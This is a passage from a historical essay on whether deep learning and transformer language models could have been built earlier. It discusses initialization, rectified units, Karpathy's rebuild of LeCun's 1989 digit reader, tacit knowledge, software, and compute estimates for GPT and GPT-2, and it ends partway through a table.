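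| Type of unit and initial weights | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid, usual weights | 82.6 | 2.2 | 57.3 | 70.7 |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2 | 1.8 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Tanh, scaled weights | 15.6 | 1.6 | 52.9 | 68.6 |

On the shapes, the sigmoid network did little better than guessing, which would get about 89 percent wrong. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the lower layers are random at first and their activity doesn't help identify the picture, so training reduces its influence by pushing the outputs of the top hidden layer towards zero. The sigmoid curve is flat at that end, which cuts off the signal to the layers below, whereas the tanh curve is steepest at zero, so learning can continue. A network with four hidden sigmoid layers slowly recovered from this, but one with five never did.

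The scaled weights made a big difference only on the shapes, where the program could draw as many new examples as needed. On the digits, they removed 12 errors per 10,000. The shapes experiment would also have been hard to run much earlier. Glorot and Bengio compared learning rates after five million updates of ten pictures each, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a network of this size. That would have taken nearly five years on LeCun's typical workstation of the 1990s.

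Rectified units remove the slope problem because a unit's slope is exactly 1 whenever it is on, so the signal passes through it undiminished. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio point out in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that about half the hidden units output zero at the start of training, and those units pass nothing back. They worried that this might hurt learning and tried a smooth version that never reaches zero, but without pretraining it did worse than the plain rectifier on all four of their tasks.

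On a set of 82 million distorted characters, a network with three hidden layers of rectified units misclassified 32.6 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for one with tanh units. Pretraining, Hinton's 2006 method, did not improve the rectified network's results on that set, but it cut the error rate on the much smaller MNIST set of digits from 1.43 to 1.20 percent. Researchers had used rectified units in models of the brain in the 1990s, mostly in recurrent networks, so the formula was already available to try in deep networks.

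Cross-entropy fixes a similar fault at the output. Suppose a sigmoid output unit gives 0.01 where the right answer is 1. With squared error, the error changes with the unit's total input at a rate of (0.01 − 1) × 0.0099, or about −0.0098, where 0.0099 is the slope of the sigmoid. A unit that is confidently wrong therefore gets hardly any correction. Cross-entropy measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This cancels the slope, so the rate is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99, about a hundred times as large. Glorot and Bengio say cross-entropy worked much better than squared error for classification, and they credit the observation to a 1988 paper by Solla, Levin and Fleisher.

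Residual connections add a copy of each layer's input to its output. The copy has a slope of 1 whatever the weights are, so the signal can bypass the layer. In 2015, these connections made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. AlexNet, which had eight layers, did not use them.

### The 1989 digit reader with modern methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tested how much modern training methods could have improved the digit-recognition network that LeCun and colleagues trained at Bell Labs in 1989. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training it took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version took about 90 seconds on a MacBook Air, without using its graphics processor.

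The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and used the same number of training and test examples. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper left out. His copy roughly matched the original, making 82 errors on 2,007 test digits against the original's 102. He then added modern methods one after another.

| Version | Test errors out of 2,007 |
| --- | --- |
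| Karpathy's copy of the 1989 network | 82 |
| With cross-entropy loss | 87 |
| Also with AdamW, a method that adapts the step size for each weight | 72 |
| Also with shifts of up to one pixel | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified units | 32 |
| The 1989 methods with 50,000 training digits | 54 |
| Modern methods and 50,000 training digits | 24 |

Modern training methods alone removed about 60 percent of the errors. They required 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training that took three days in 1989 would have taken almost twelve. The improvement would have been useful to a post office because, if errors fall at random, the share of five-digit postcodes the network read correctly would have risen from 81 to 92 percent.

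More than half of the improvement came when Karpathy added the shifts. They were also the least novel part of the recipe, since Pomerleau was shifting camera pictures for ALVINN within about three years of the original experiment. The methods that make deep networks trainable helped much less. Cross-entropy eliminated every error on the training digits but didn't help on the test digits, and Karpathy found no substantial gain from rectified units alone. The 1989 network had only four layers and already used tanh, so fading signals weren't much of a problem for it.

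The smaller differences in the table could be luck. When a network makes about 80 errors, chance alone will often move the count by nine or so. Karpathy also chose his changes while looking at the test results, which makes the final score look a little better than it should. Neither effect is large enough to explain the fall from 82 errors to 32.

The two rows with 50,000 digits also show how much data from bank and post office archives could have helped. Seven times the data, with no new methods, cut the errors by a third. The network then got 2.0 percent of its training digits and 2.7 percent of the test digits wrong. Because it was too small to learn more, and extra examples mainly narrow the gap between those two figures, even millions more digits would probably have left its error rate at around 2 percent.

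Karpathy reached the same conclusion. He tried a few other recent ideas, including a miniature transformer, and none beat the old design at that size. He judged that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system any further. A bigger network would also have been slower at reading digits once it was trained, which matters in a machine that sorts mail.

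The extra training time would soon have stopped mattering. The twelve-day job takes about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or six hours on the workstation LeCun describes. In the mid-1990s, someone with today's methods could therefore have improved a digit reader within a day, but the improved system would still only have read digits.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Karpathy in effect kept the computer fixed and changed the methods. Cireşan, Meier and two colleagues in Switzerland had already done roughly the reverse in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). They asked why nobody had simply trained very large ordinary networks on MNIST. They used no convolution, pretraining, dropout or rectified units. They trained on a single graphics card with what they called "good old" backpropagation, updating the weights after every picture.

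The best network had five hidden layers and 12.11 million weights. After 114.5 hours of training, it got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, an error rate of 0.35 percent. Its second-ranked answer was correct for 30 of those 35. The previous records were 0.39 percent for a convolutional network with pretraining and 0.40 percent for one without. A smaller network with 1.34 million weights reached 0.49 percent in about a day.

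The graphics card did the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the computer's main processor, so the record run would have taken about six months without it. Cireşan and colleagues say the processors of the 1990s were at least 20 times slower than that main processor. On one of those, the run would have taken at least ten years. Splitting it among several PCs would hardly have helped, because the weights changed after every picture.

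A less ambitious run would have been possible. Their networks got below 1 percent error in under two hours on the card, which would have taken roughly two months on a 1990s processor. A patient group could have waited that long for one result.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Their experiment is good evidence that deep networks could learn without most of today's training methods, but it wasn't quite as simple as the title suggests. Before each pass through the training set, they rotated, stretched and warped every digit, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping, which Simard and colleagues had introduced only in 2003, imitates the wobble of a writer's hand. These distortions are much less suited to photographs.

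The "simple" networks also had well-chosen starting weights. These were drawn from between −0.05 and 0.05, and the networks used a version of tanh with a slope of 1.14 at zero. By Glorot and Bengio's formula, this combination changes the size of the signal by only about 4 percent in a layer of 1,000 units. Whether by luck or trial and error, the networks already had one of the six changes in the table.

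Results on photographs also favour the hardware explanation, though the old idea of convolution also helped somewhat. On CIFAR-10, networks with Glorot and Bengio's scaled weights had an error rate of 52.9 percent, and networks with rectified units had 50.9 percent without pretraining. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 19.5 percent for convolutional networks trained on graphics cards, again with simple backpropagation. The gap is very large, although the comparison is loose because the training setups differed.

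The newer methods helped AlexNet more. Its designers measured a sixfold speed-up from rectified units, which equals about four years of hardware progress by Schmidhuber's rule of thumb. Dropout also limited the network's overfitting. These gains depended on having a large network, so the slower the computers, the less the methods would have helped.

### Ten examples per weight

A time traveller would also have had to argue against the belief that the amount of training data should limit a network's size. The engineer Bernard Widrow suggested in 1987 that a network needs ten training examples for every weight. Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, call this "Uncle Bernie's Rule". By this rule, AlexNet would have needed 600 million labelled pictures, 500 times as many as it had.

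In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) gave the rule a theoretical basis. If a network can fit any labels, even random ones, then fitting the real labels is no evidence that it has learned anything general. The largest number of examples a network can fit however they are labeled is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is roughly equal to its number of weights. Baum and Haussler estimated that the number of examples should be about the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 10 percent, this gives ten examples per weight, the same as Widrow's rule.

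They got this simple rule by leaving out a constant and a logarithm. With both included, a network of 10,000 weights and 1,000 units would need about 40 million examples for their guarantee to hold, compared with 100,000 under the rule. They said the constant was certainly too high. They also proved that a learner with too few examples will fail on some possible sets of data. Real handwriting need not be one of those sets, so the theory was a poor guide to practice here.

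The belief influenced how people designed networks. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) gives its basic design principle as minimising the number of learned weights without reducing the network's computing power too much. This was one reason to use convolution, which shares weights across the image. Even so, the digit network in Karpathy's test worked with fewer training examples than weights.

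Experiments soon suggested that the rule was too cautious. Morgan and Bourlard trained networks to recognise speech sounds from 26,767 examples. The best had 20 hidden units and slightly fewer weights than examples, and it got 62.7 percent of the test sounds right. A network with ten times as many weights still got 59.6 percent. Early stopping made this possible. They checked the network on separate examples during training and ended the run when it stopped improving. They still thought that networks with far more weights than data would do worse than smaller ones.

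Lawrence and colleagues found a case where larger networks did better. They trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs, five of each person. The smallest network had 7,810 weights and the largest had 18,210, or 364 per photograph. The largest made the fewest mistakes on new photographs, and training all of them for twice as long didn't change that. They used neither early stopping nor any other protection against overfitting. They explained the result by saying that extra weights help training avoid getting stuck, much as Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed in 1986. The experiment was small, with only 50 test photographs, and they warned against concluding that larger networks are always better.

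Bartlett gave a theoretical explanation at about the same time. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* proved that a network with any number of weights can generalise well if the total size of the weights into each unit is small and the network fits its training examples by a clear margin. Small weights keep the units in the nearly straight part of the sigmoid, so even a huge network behaves like a simple one. Training starts with small weights and enlarges them gradually, so early stopping tends to keep them small.

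Bartlett's proof would not have persuaded anyone to build AlexNet, because its guarantee is practically worthless for a deep network. His bound on the extra error rises with the total weight per unit, raised to a power that depends on the number of layers. That power is 3 for two layers and 36 for eight, the number in AlexNet. Bartlett was still right that the number of weights was the wrong thing to worry about.

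At the end of the decade, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, still described it as conventional wisdom that networks with too many hidden units generalize poorly, though the first report they knew of against this belief dated from 1991. They tried networks with up to 800 hidden units and about 100,000 weights on seven problems, including NETtalk's and ALVINN's, with at most 1,000 training examples each. Networks that were too large did worse on only three of the seven, and only slightly. During training, a large network passed through stages in which it behaved much like the best smaller ones, so early stopping could end training at the right stage.

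These results left less reason to keep networks small, but little reason to make them enormous. On most of the seven problems, a large network was about as good as a medium one but took much longer to train. The rule doesn't seem to have stopped people who did have a reason to build large networks. Lawrence and colleagues mention that by 1994 Bourlard and Morgan, who had tested the rule five years earlier, were reporting speech networks with up to 1.5 million weights.

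## How much depended on unwritten know-how and software?

In the 1990s, someone who had read all the papers on neural networks could still fail to get one to learn, because some of what experienced researchers knew was only in their heads or their own programs. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge, and summarized it in the 1960s by saying that we can know more than we can tell. If most researchers lacked this skill, they would have needed teaching as well as the right formulas to succeed earlier.

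### The laser nobody built from the papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new gas laser spread after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He found nobody who had got one working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one.

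Some laboratories held details back. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In other cases, the builders didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult, but another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

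These problems caused delays of months, not decades. Collins estimates that the trouble with the electrodes wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. But in a later case, physicists in Moscow measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody in the West repeated the result for about 20 years. Collins stresses the importance of personal contact and trust. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) says the failed attempts fed mistrust between the laboratories, though it also calls the importance of tacit knowledge "moot".

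So a lack of know-how can delay people for decades if they rarely meet those who have it, or don't believe them. Neural network researchers published openly and went to the same conferences as everyone else, which makes the laser the closer comparison, at least for people who wanted to learn.

### What the 1989 paper left out

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the digit reader that Karpathy rebuilt in 2022. Karpathy could not copy it exactly. Units in the second hidden layer took input from only some of the groups of units in the layer below, and the paper describes how those groups were chosen only as "a scheme that will not be discussed here".

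The size of the initial weights was unclear too. In Karpathy's copy, the limit of the range looked like "2 4 / F", where *F* is the number of connections into a unit. He guessed that a decimal point and a square root had dropped out, which would make it 2.4/√*F*. For a unit with 100 connections, the square root raises the limit from 0.024 to 0.24. He may be wrong about the square root, because the 1994 textbook formula that Lawrence and colleagues used doesn't have one.

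Even with these guesses, Karpathy's network made slightly fewer errors than the original. This suggests that the paper didn't omit anything essential. It is weaker evidence that a reader in 1989 could have reproduced the result, because Karpathy could base his guesses on 33 years of other people's experience.

Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the omission. The group's next paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, includes a full table of the same connections for an improved network. It also says the group started from a design with four times as many weights and cut it down with a procedure it described in a separate paper.

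Still, support vector machines, the rival method, were easier for an outsider to learn. Hinton told his students in 2012 that support vector machines had required less expertise and given repeatable results. Training one means solving a problem with a single best answer, so two people with the same data and settings get the same result. Neural networks start from random weights, so their results can differ, and it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the method, the settings or the program.

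### The craft in print

In 1996 Jenny Orr and Klaus-Robert Müller organised a workshop on the tricks that made neural networks work. It led to their book *Neural Networks: Tricks of the Trade* (1998), which has parts on faster learning, overfitting and building knowledge of a task into a network. Its best-known chapter, *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), began as a workshop talk called "The BackPropagation CookBook". The chapter explains tricks that were "rarely exposed in serious technical publications", and the table gives its main rules.

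| Rule in 1998 | Reason | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update the weights after each example, not after a full pass | Examples resemble one another, so a full pass repeats much of the same information | Survives, usually with small groups of examples (128 for AlexNet) |
| Shuffle the examples | A network learns more from an example unlike the last one | Survives |
| Shift and scale every input so that its average is zero and all inputs vary about equally | Otherwise no single step size suits all the weights | Survives, and many later networks also do this between layers |
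| Use a squashing formula centred on zero, 1.7159 tanh(2*x*/3) | It keeps the inputs to the next layer centred too | Rectified units mostly replaced it |
| Aim for outputs of ±1, well inside that formula's limits | Otherwise the weights keep growing as the outputs chase a limit they can't reach | Cross-entropy made it unnecessary for classification |
| Draw initial weights with a standard deviation of 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of connections into the unit | Units start on the steep part of the curve | Survives, with a correction for rectified units |
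| Give each weight its own step size | The error is much more sensitive to some weights than to others | Survives in automatic methods such as AdamW |

For layers of equal size, the rule for initial weights matches what Glorot and Bengio recommended in 2010, so the right size had by then been in print for twelve years. They criticised the usual practice, which used the same number as the limit of the range instead of as the standard deviation. Confusing the two is easy and may be how the practice arose.

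This is fairly good evidence that publishing the rules didn't spread the skill, though some groups did follow them. Cireşan and colleagues' 2010 digit network, for example, used a squashing function with the same slope at zero as the 1998 one. But wrong initial weights seriously harmed only deep networks, which few people were training in 1998.

The experts were also unsure which tricks mattered, as the laser builders were about their electrodes. When Montavon and Müller introduced the second edition in 2012, which added 14 years of tricks, they warned that some might lack solid theory or formal testing. Bengio called the advice in his chapter "a guideline, to be tried and challenged".

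Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, at Microsoft, had already challenged some of this know-how in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), complaining that people thought training a neural network took "arcane black magic". They tried several standard refinements on the MNIST digits, including momentum, weight decay (which steadily shrinks the weights) and separate step sizes for different parts of the network. None helped, so they left them all out and still got the best MNIST result they knew of, an error rate of 0.4 percent.

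They suggested that some of the tricks were responses to slow computers. Their hardware was about 30 times faster than that used in similar experiments eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the data. This fits the 1998 rules, most of which are ways to learn more from each pass. Some of the know-how therefore substituted for computing power, and a researcher with a fast enough machine could do without it. But this has limits, because AlexNet used both momentum and weight decay on its much harder task.

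### Software

Simard and colleagues at Microsoft thought that engineers avoided convolutional networks because they were hard to program. In one layer of their network, a window five units wide moves two units at a time along rows of 13 units. Each unit in the layer above takes input from exactly five adjacent units, but a unit at the end of a row feeds only one unit above, while a unit in the middle feeds two or three. The usual way to program the backward pass is to go through the lower units one by one and collect the error from every unit each one feeds, which requires special treatment at the edges. Simard's group instead went through the upper units and passed the error down to the five units that feed each one, which was sometimes slower but much simpler.

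They also recommended an automatic check for mistakes. The program changes a number very slightly, runs the network forward, and checks whether the output changes at the rate the backward pass calculated. They needed this check because faulty programs "sometimes yield reasonable results". Unlike a faulty laser, which usually produces no light, a faulty network may just learn less well, and its owner could easily conclude that neural networks are mediocre.

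LeCun and Bottou had dealt with much of this in SN, the simulator they began in 1987. Users built a network from standard modules, and the software worked out the backward pass. Bottou recalls in *Neuristique s.a* that the first version already had convolutional networks and fast training. Some of the know-how came with the software. According to *SN GUI* (2024), version 2.8 had built-in rules for training large networks and two graphical tools for designing and training them.

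LeCun partly blames the field's decline on institutions that wouldn't release their software. Bell Labs kept its own version of SN internal, but Neuristique, a company Bottou and some friends founded in 1988, sold another version to anyone who could pay. Leading research organisations around the world bought licences. The price probably kept out many students, but the well-funded laboratories, which had the best chance of training a large network, could have had the software a decade before it was free.

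Most other researchers had to work out their gradients by hand, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls "tedious and error-prone". The alternative is automatic differentiation, in which a program records every elementary operation in a calculation, then goes backward through the record and applies the chain rule of calculus to each one. Backpropagation is a special case. The textbook traces automatic differentiation to 1964, but *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) still described it as "underused, if not unknown" in machine learning, despite its wide use elsewhere.

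This part of the delay looks avoidable. Working out derivatives automatically for small networks didn't require a supercomputer, and two people wrote a usable system, SN, in the 1980s. Automatic differentiation would have let more people try new designs, though every trial would still have been slow.

The change came with Theano, which a group at the University of Montréal started in 2008, according to *A detailed comparative study of open source deep learning frameworks* (2019). A user wrote the formula for a model, and Theano derived the gradient and produced code for an ordinary processor or a GPU. It also replaced formulas that cause rounding errors, such as log(1 + *x*) for very small *x*, with safer ones. *Theano* (2012) lists shorter programs and fewer opportunities for error among the benefits. Torch, another free library, and Caffe, which appeared after AlexNet, also made neural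 networks easier to use.

### A newcomer in 1995 and in 2014

A student who wanted to train a convolutional network in 1995 could ask her department to buy the SN simulator. Universities gave away other simulators, such as Stuttgart's SNNS, but these were mainly for other types of network. Without SN, she had to write and debug the forward and backward passes herself, probably in C. The *Tricks of the Trade* book did not come out until 1998, so unless she knew someone at a place like Bell Labs, she had to find the settings by trial and error. The Bell Labs group's improved digit network took three days to train on a SPARCstation, a 1989 workstation. At that speed, trying ten combinations of settings would have taken a month, and a mistake in the program could have invalidated all ten runs.

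In 2014 a researcher could download Caffe, free software that came with tested code, finished reference models and connections to Python and MATLAB (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014). On one GPU it could process more than 40 million images a day, or the ImageNet contest's training set in about 43 minutes. Training takes about three times as much work per image as this processing, so 90 passes through the set would have taken roughly eight days.

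Better software was only part of the difference. Someone running 1995 programs on a 2014 computer could have repeated each digit experiment in minutes and found good settings without expert help. Using Caffe on a 1995 computer would have saved weeks of programming but still produced only a digit reader.

LeCun gives software a bigger role. He says the free libraries contained the engineering tricks needed to make networks work, so others could easily repeat the record-breaking results. Krizhevsky's team released its code too, and within two years almost everyone in computer vision was using convolutional networks. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Jeffrey Dean of Google also credits open-source software with greatly increasing the number of people who could use machine learning.

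Free software probably helped neural networks spread quickly after 2012, although AlexNet's large margin of victory would have attracted people anyway. It doesn't explain the victory itself, because Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code even though Theano was already available.

### Did the groups with know-how pull ahead?

If know-how had been the main obstacle, the few groups that had it should have been far ahead of everyone else. Bell Labs is the best test because it had LeCun, Bottou, its own version of SN, and special chips for running networks. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared their networks with other methods on handwritten characters. The cheque reader was a commercial success.

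But the group's lead was small even on digits. In Simard and colleagues' list of MNIST results, the best Bell Labs networks have error rates of 0.7 and 0.8 percent, while a support vector machine trained on altered copies of the digits has a rate of 0.6 percent. Researchers also used SN to write early versions of support vector machines. The people with the best neural network software could evidently compare the two methods, and some of them found support vector machines worth developing.

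Microsoft's group got further on digits, but doubling the number of feature detectors in its network's second layer from 50 to 100 brought no improvement, so its MNIST results were no reason to build a bigger network. The group was interested in faxes, scanned documents and handwriting on tablet computers. LeCun notes that Microsoft researchers also ran convolutional networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky did. So the company had the know-how and the right hardware, but before ImageNet there was no large public test of image recognition that could show the value of a much bigger network.

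AlexNet won the ImageNet competition only three years after the dataset came out, so missing know-how or software can't have delayed success by more than about three years once the data existed. Part of that time went into developing dropout.

This doesn't rule out a longer delay if the pictures and GPUs had arrived in 1995, when fewer people had the skills. Even the experts of 1995 had learned on networks with thousands of weights. They could not have known which of their tricks would still work with 60 million weights until someone had a computer fast enough to test them.

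## Could transformer language models have been built years before 2018?

Language models don't need labeled data, so the remaining possible reasons why GPT and BERT appeared only in 2018 are the transformer design, computing power and the availability of text.

### Predicting the next word

A language model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It can write by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating. In the 1990s the standard method was the n-gram model, a table of how often each word followed each short combination of words in a large body of text. Most researchers counted three-word combinations, so a prediction depended on only the two previous words. Even then, a vocabulary of 17,000 words allowed 4.9 trillion combinations, and almost none of them appeared in the training text. For the missing ones, the model used its counts of shorter combinations.

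*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network. The network represents each word by a list of 30 to 100 numbers, called a word vector, which it learns along with its other weights. Words used in similar ways end up with similar vectors. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" therefore gives a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", even if the second sentence was not in its training data.

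This took much more computation than looking up a table. To give one word a probability, the network has to calculate a score for every word in the vocabulary. With 17,000 words and 100 hidden units, the output layer alone has 1.7 million weights. At six FLOP per weight, training takes about 10 million FLOP per word of text, or one second on LeCun's typical workstation of the 1990s. A single pass through 10 million words would have taken nearly four months.

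Bengio's group trained the network on several processors at once. At first the processors spent most of their time waiting for their turn to change the weights, so the researchers let them overwrite one another's changes and accepted the errors. The network beat the best n-gram models, and did better still when the researchers combined its predictions with those of an n-gram model.

### Earlier attempts

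Bengio and colleagues had first published the design in 2000, and others had trained networks on similar tasks long before. In the late 1980s, Nakamura and Shikano trained a network to predict the next word's category, such as noun or verb, from the categories of the previous two words (*A Study of English Word Category Prediction Based on Neural Networks*). A table covering every sequence of three categories, with 89 categories to choose from, needs 704,969 numbers. Their network predicted about as well with 4,649 weights, and it still gave reasonable predictions for combinations missing from the training text, where the table gave none. They were also training a version that used the previous three words, but it took a long time to train and was not yet significantly better.

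In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and Heil, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, used a network to predict the next character of a text from the previous five. They wanted to compress files, which a program can do by giving shorter codes to the characters it predicts are likely. After training on 40 articles from a Munich newspaper, their system compressed other articles from the same paper by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for the widely used program gzip. On a different newspaper the gap was smaller, at 2.25 against 2.03.

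Schmidhuber and Heil's network had about 207,000 weights and was trained on 25 passes through about 600,000 characters. Training took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP, equivalent to three weeks on LeCun's workstation. The network compressed text about a thousand times more slowly than standard programs. Schmidhuber and Heil expected a window longer than five characters to work better, but said they couldn't run extensive experiments on their computers.

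Researchers had the basic idea of a neural language model by the late 1980s. They kept the models small and the context windows short because they had little computing power, and none of these models could have written a coherent paragraph.

### How attention works

A longer window needs more weights, since each position has its own. An LSTM avoids this by reading one word at a time and updating a memory of fixed size, but what it keeps at each step can't depend on the words that come later. Attention gives the network direct access to every earlier word.

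Suppose a network is processing the word "bank" in "the river bank". It multiplies each word's vector by three tables of learned weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query for "bank" with each word's key by multiplying them number by number and adding the products, which gives each word a score. It divides each score by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep the scores from growing too large.

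Suppose the scores are 0 for "the", 2 for "river" and 1 for "bank". A formula called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares of 9, 67 and 24 percent. The output is the average of the three values, weighted by those shares, so the new vector for "bank" contains a lot of information about "river". vgel's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* implements this calculation for a whole text in one line of Python.

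In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber published a design very similar to the transformer, called "fast weights", in which one network writes temporary weights for another as it reads. For each input, it produces a key **k** and a value **v** and adds their product **vk**ᵀ to the temporary weights. Multiplying those weights by a query **q** gives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. This is attention without the softmax step. Gwern, in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, calls it a historical anticipation of the transformer, but Schmidhuber tried it only on small artificial tasks.

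Attention caught on after 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent network for translation. The transformer of 2017 dropped recurrence and stacked layers of attention and ordinary layers. During training it can process all positions in a text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them in order.

Gwern's essay sketches a route from n-gram tables through Bengio's 2003 network to the transformer, in which each step fixes an obvious weakness of the one before. He says that the step to queries, keys and values is the trickiest and isn't obvious, and that the real transformer came out of a huge amount of trial and error. A logical route reconstructed afterwards is weak evidence that people could have followed it at the time.

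### How early could a computer have trained one?

dynomight's figure of 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 is a compromise. dynomight lists four estimates, which range from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. There is now a better check. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Each chip has a top speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so at 40 percent of that speed the total would be just under 10²¹.

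GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the first GPT came out in 2018, and OpenAI estimated that training it took about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a twelfth as much as GPT-2. The table gives the time each model would have taken on the fastest machine of its day. As in the estimates for AlexNet, the shorter times assume Linpack speed and the longer ones assume 17 percent of the theoretical peak.

| Machine | GPT | GPT-2 |
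| --- | --- | --- |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 2 to 8½ years | 24 to 102 years |
| ASCI White, 2000 | 6½ to 15 months | 6½ to 15 years |
| BlueGene/L, November 2005 | 3½ to 15 days | 41 to 185 days |

If ASCI Red had started training GPT-2 in November 1997, it would have finished in 2021 at the earliest, two years after OpenAI announced the model. BlueGene/L could have done the arithmetic in six months, even under the pessimistic assumption. A laboratory could have trained the first GPT as early as about 2000 if it had been willing to dedicate its best machine to the job for most of a year.

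Fitting GPT-2 onto BlueGene/L would have been difficult but probably possible. Training with Adam, the usual method for transformers, requires storing four numbers for each of the model's 1.5 billion weights, or about 24 GB in total. Each of the machine's 65,536 nodes had only half a gigabyte of memory, so at least 48 nodes would have had to share each copy of the model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 512 passages at a time, so programmers could have assigned 128 nodes to each passage. They would have needed to know how to split a transformer among those nodes without losing most of the speed.

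The run would have cost between $8 million and $37 million in machine time if we spread BlueGene/L's $290 million cost over the four years it led the rankings, which comes to about $200,000 a day. Karpathy puts the cost of OpenAI's run at about $43,000.

All this assumes that the time traveller brings OpenAI's 2019 method. Someone from 2026 could do much better. Karpathy's nanochat program trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100 GPUs, for $73. If those chips run at half their top speed, the training takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. ASCI White could have done that in three to eight months, moving the earliest date for a model as capable as GPT-2 from 2005 to about 2000.

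Part of that saving comes from better text rather than better programs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes roughly a factor of five to better learning methods and a factor of eight to better text, since nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational web pages. Both figures are rough guesses by a writer who says he is no expert. If they are even nearly right, the traveller would have to bring the selected text as well as the programs.

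### Claims about Crays and minicomputers

In an online discussion, one hobbyist claimed that a four-processor Cray X-MP, a supercomputer from 1984, could have trained a language model with 7 to 10 million weights in about six months. He concluded that the bottleneck had always been ideas rather than hardware.

The arithmetic is correct if the machine could sustain the 800 million FLOP/s he assumes, which was about its theoretical top speed. At that rate, it would have done 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in six months, enough to train such a model on about 250 million words or pieces of words. But the Brown Corpus, a standard text collection of the time, had only a million words.

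The result would also have been disappointing. Researchers score language models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 100 means that the prediction is on average as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens. According to curves that a group at MIT has fitted to small transformers, one trained with the X-MP's budget would have a perplexity of about 100 on web text, while one trained with GPT-2's would have about 18. The X-MP model would have produced text that looked like English for a phrase or two.

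The same hobbyist said that a Cray T3E from the mid-1990s could have handled the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It could certainly have run the finished model, but training on all of GPT-2's text would have taken about as much computing as training the first GPT. Even ASCI Red, which was faster than any T3E, would have needed at least two years. ASCI Red could have trained the model in 16 to 69 days on 20 tokens (pieces of words) per weight, a common rule today, but the model would have been noticeably worse.

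A developer called dbrll has also demonstrated a transformer on much older hardware, the PDP-11 minicomputer (Hackaday, *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology*, 2026). dbrll's *ATTN/11* reports that the model has 1,216 weights, fits into 32 KB of memory and trains in five and a half minutes. A first version in Fortran would have needed about six and a half hours. The speed-up came largely from setting a separate step size for each part of the network and replacing ordinary decimals with whole-number arithmetic, which dbrll first worked out on a modern computer.

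This shows that attention needs no unusual hardware. But the network only learns to reverse a row of eight digits, a task with simple rules and unlimited training examples, and isn't a language model. Training it takes roughly 20 million FLOP, and the first GPT took about four trillion times as much.

### How much better is a transformer than an LSTM?

The best measurements come from an MIT group's paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to reach the same performance. It measures progress by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one.

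They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to see how much it matters. In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, they swapped modern components for older ones:

| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
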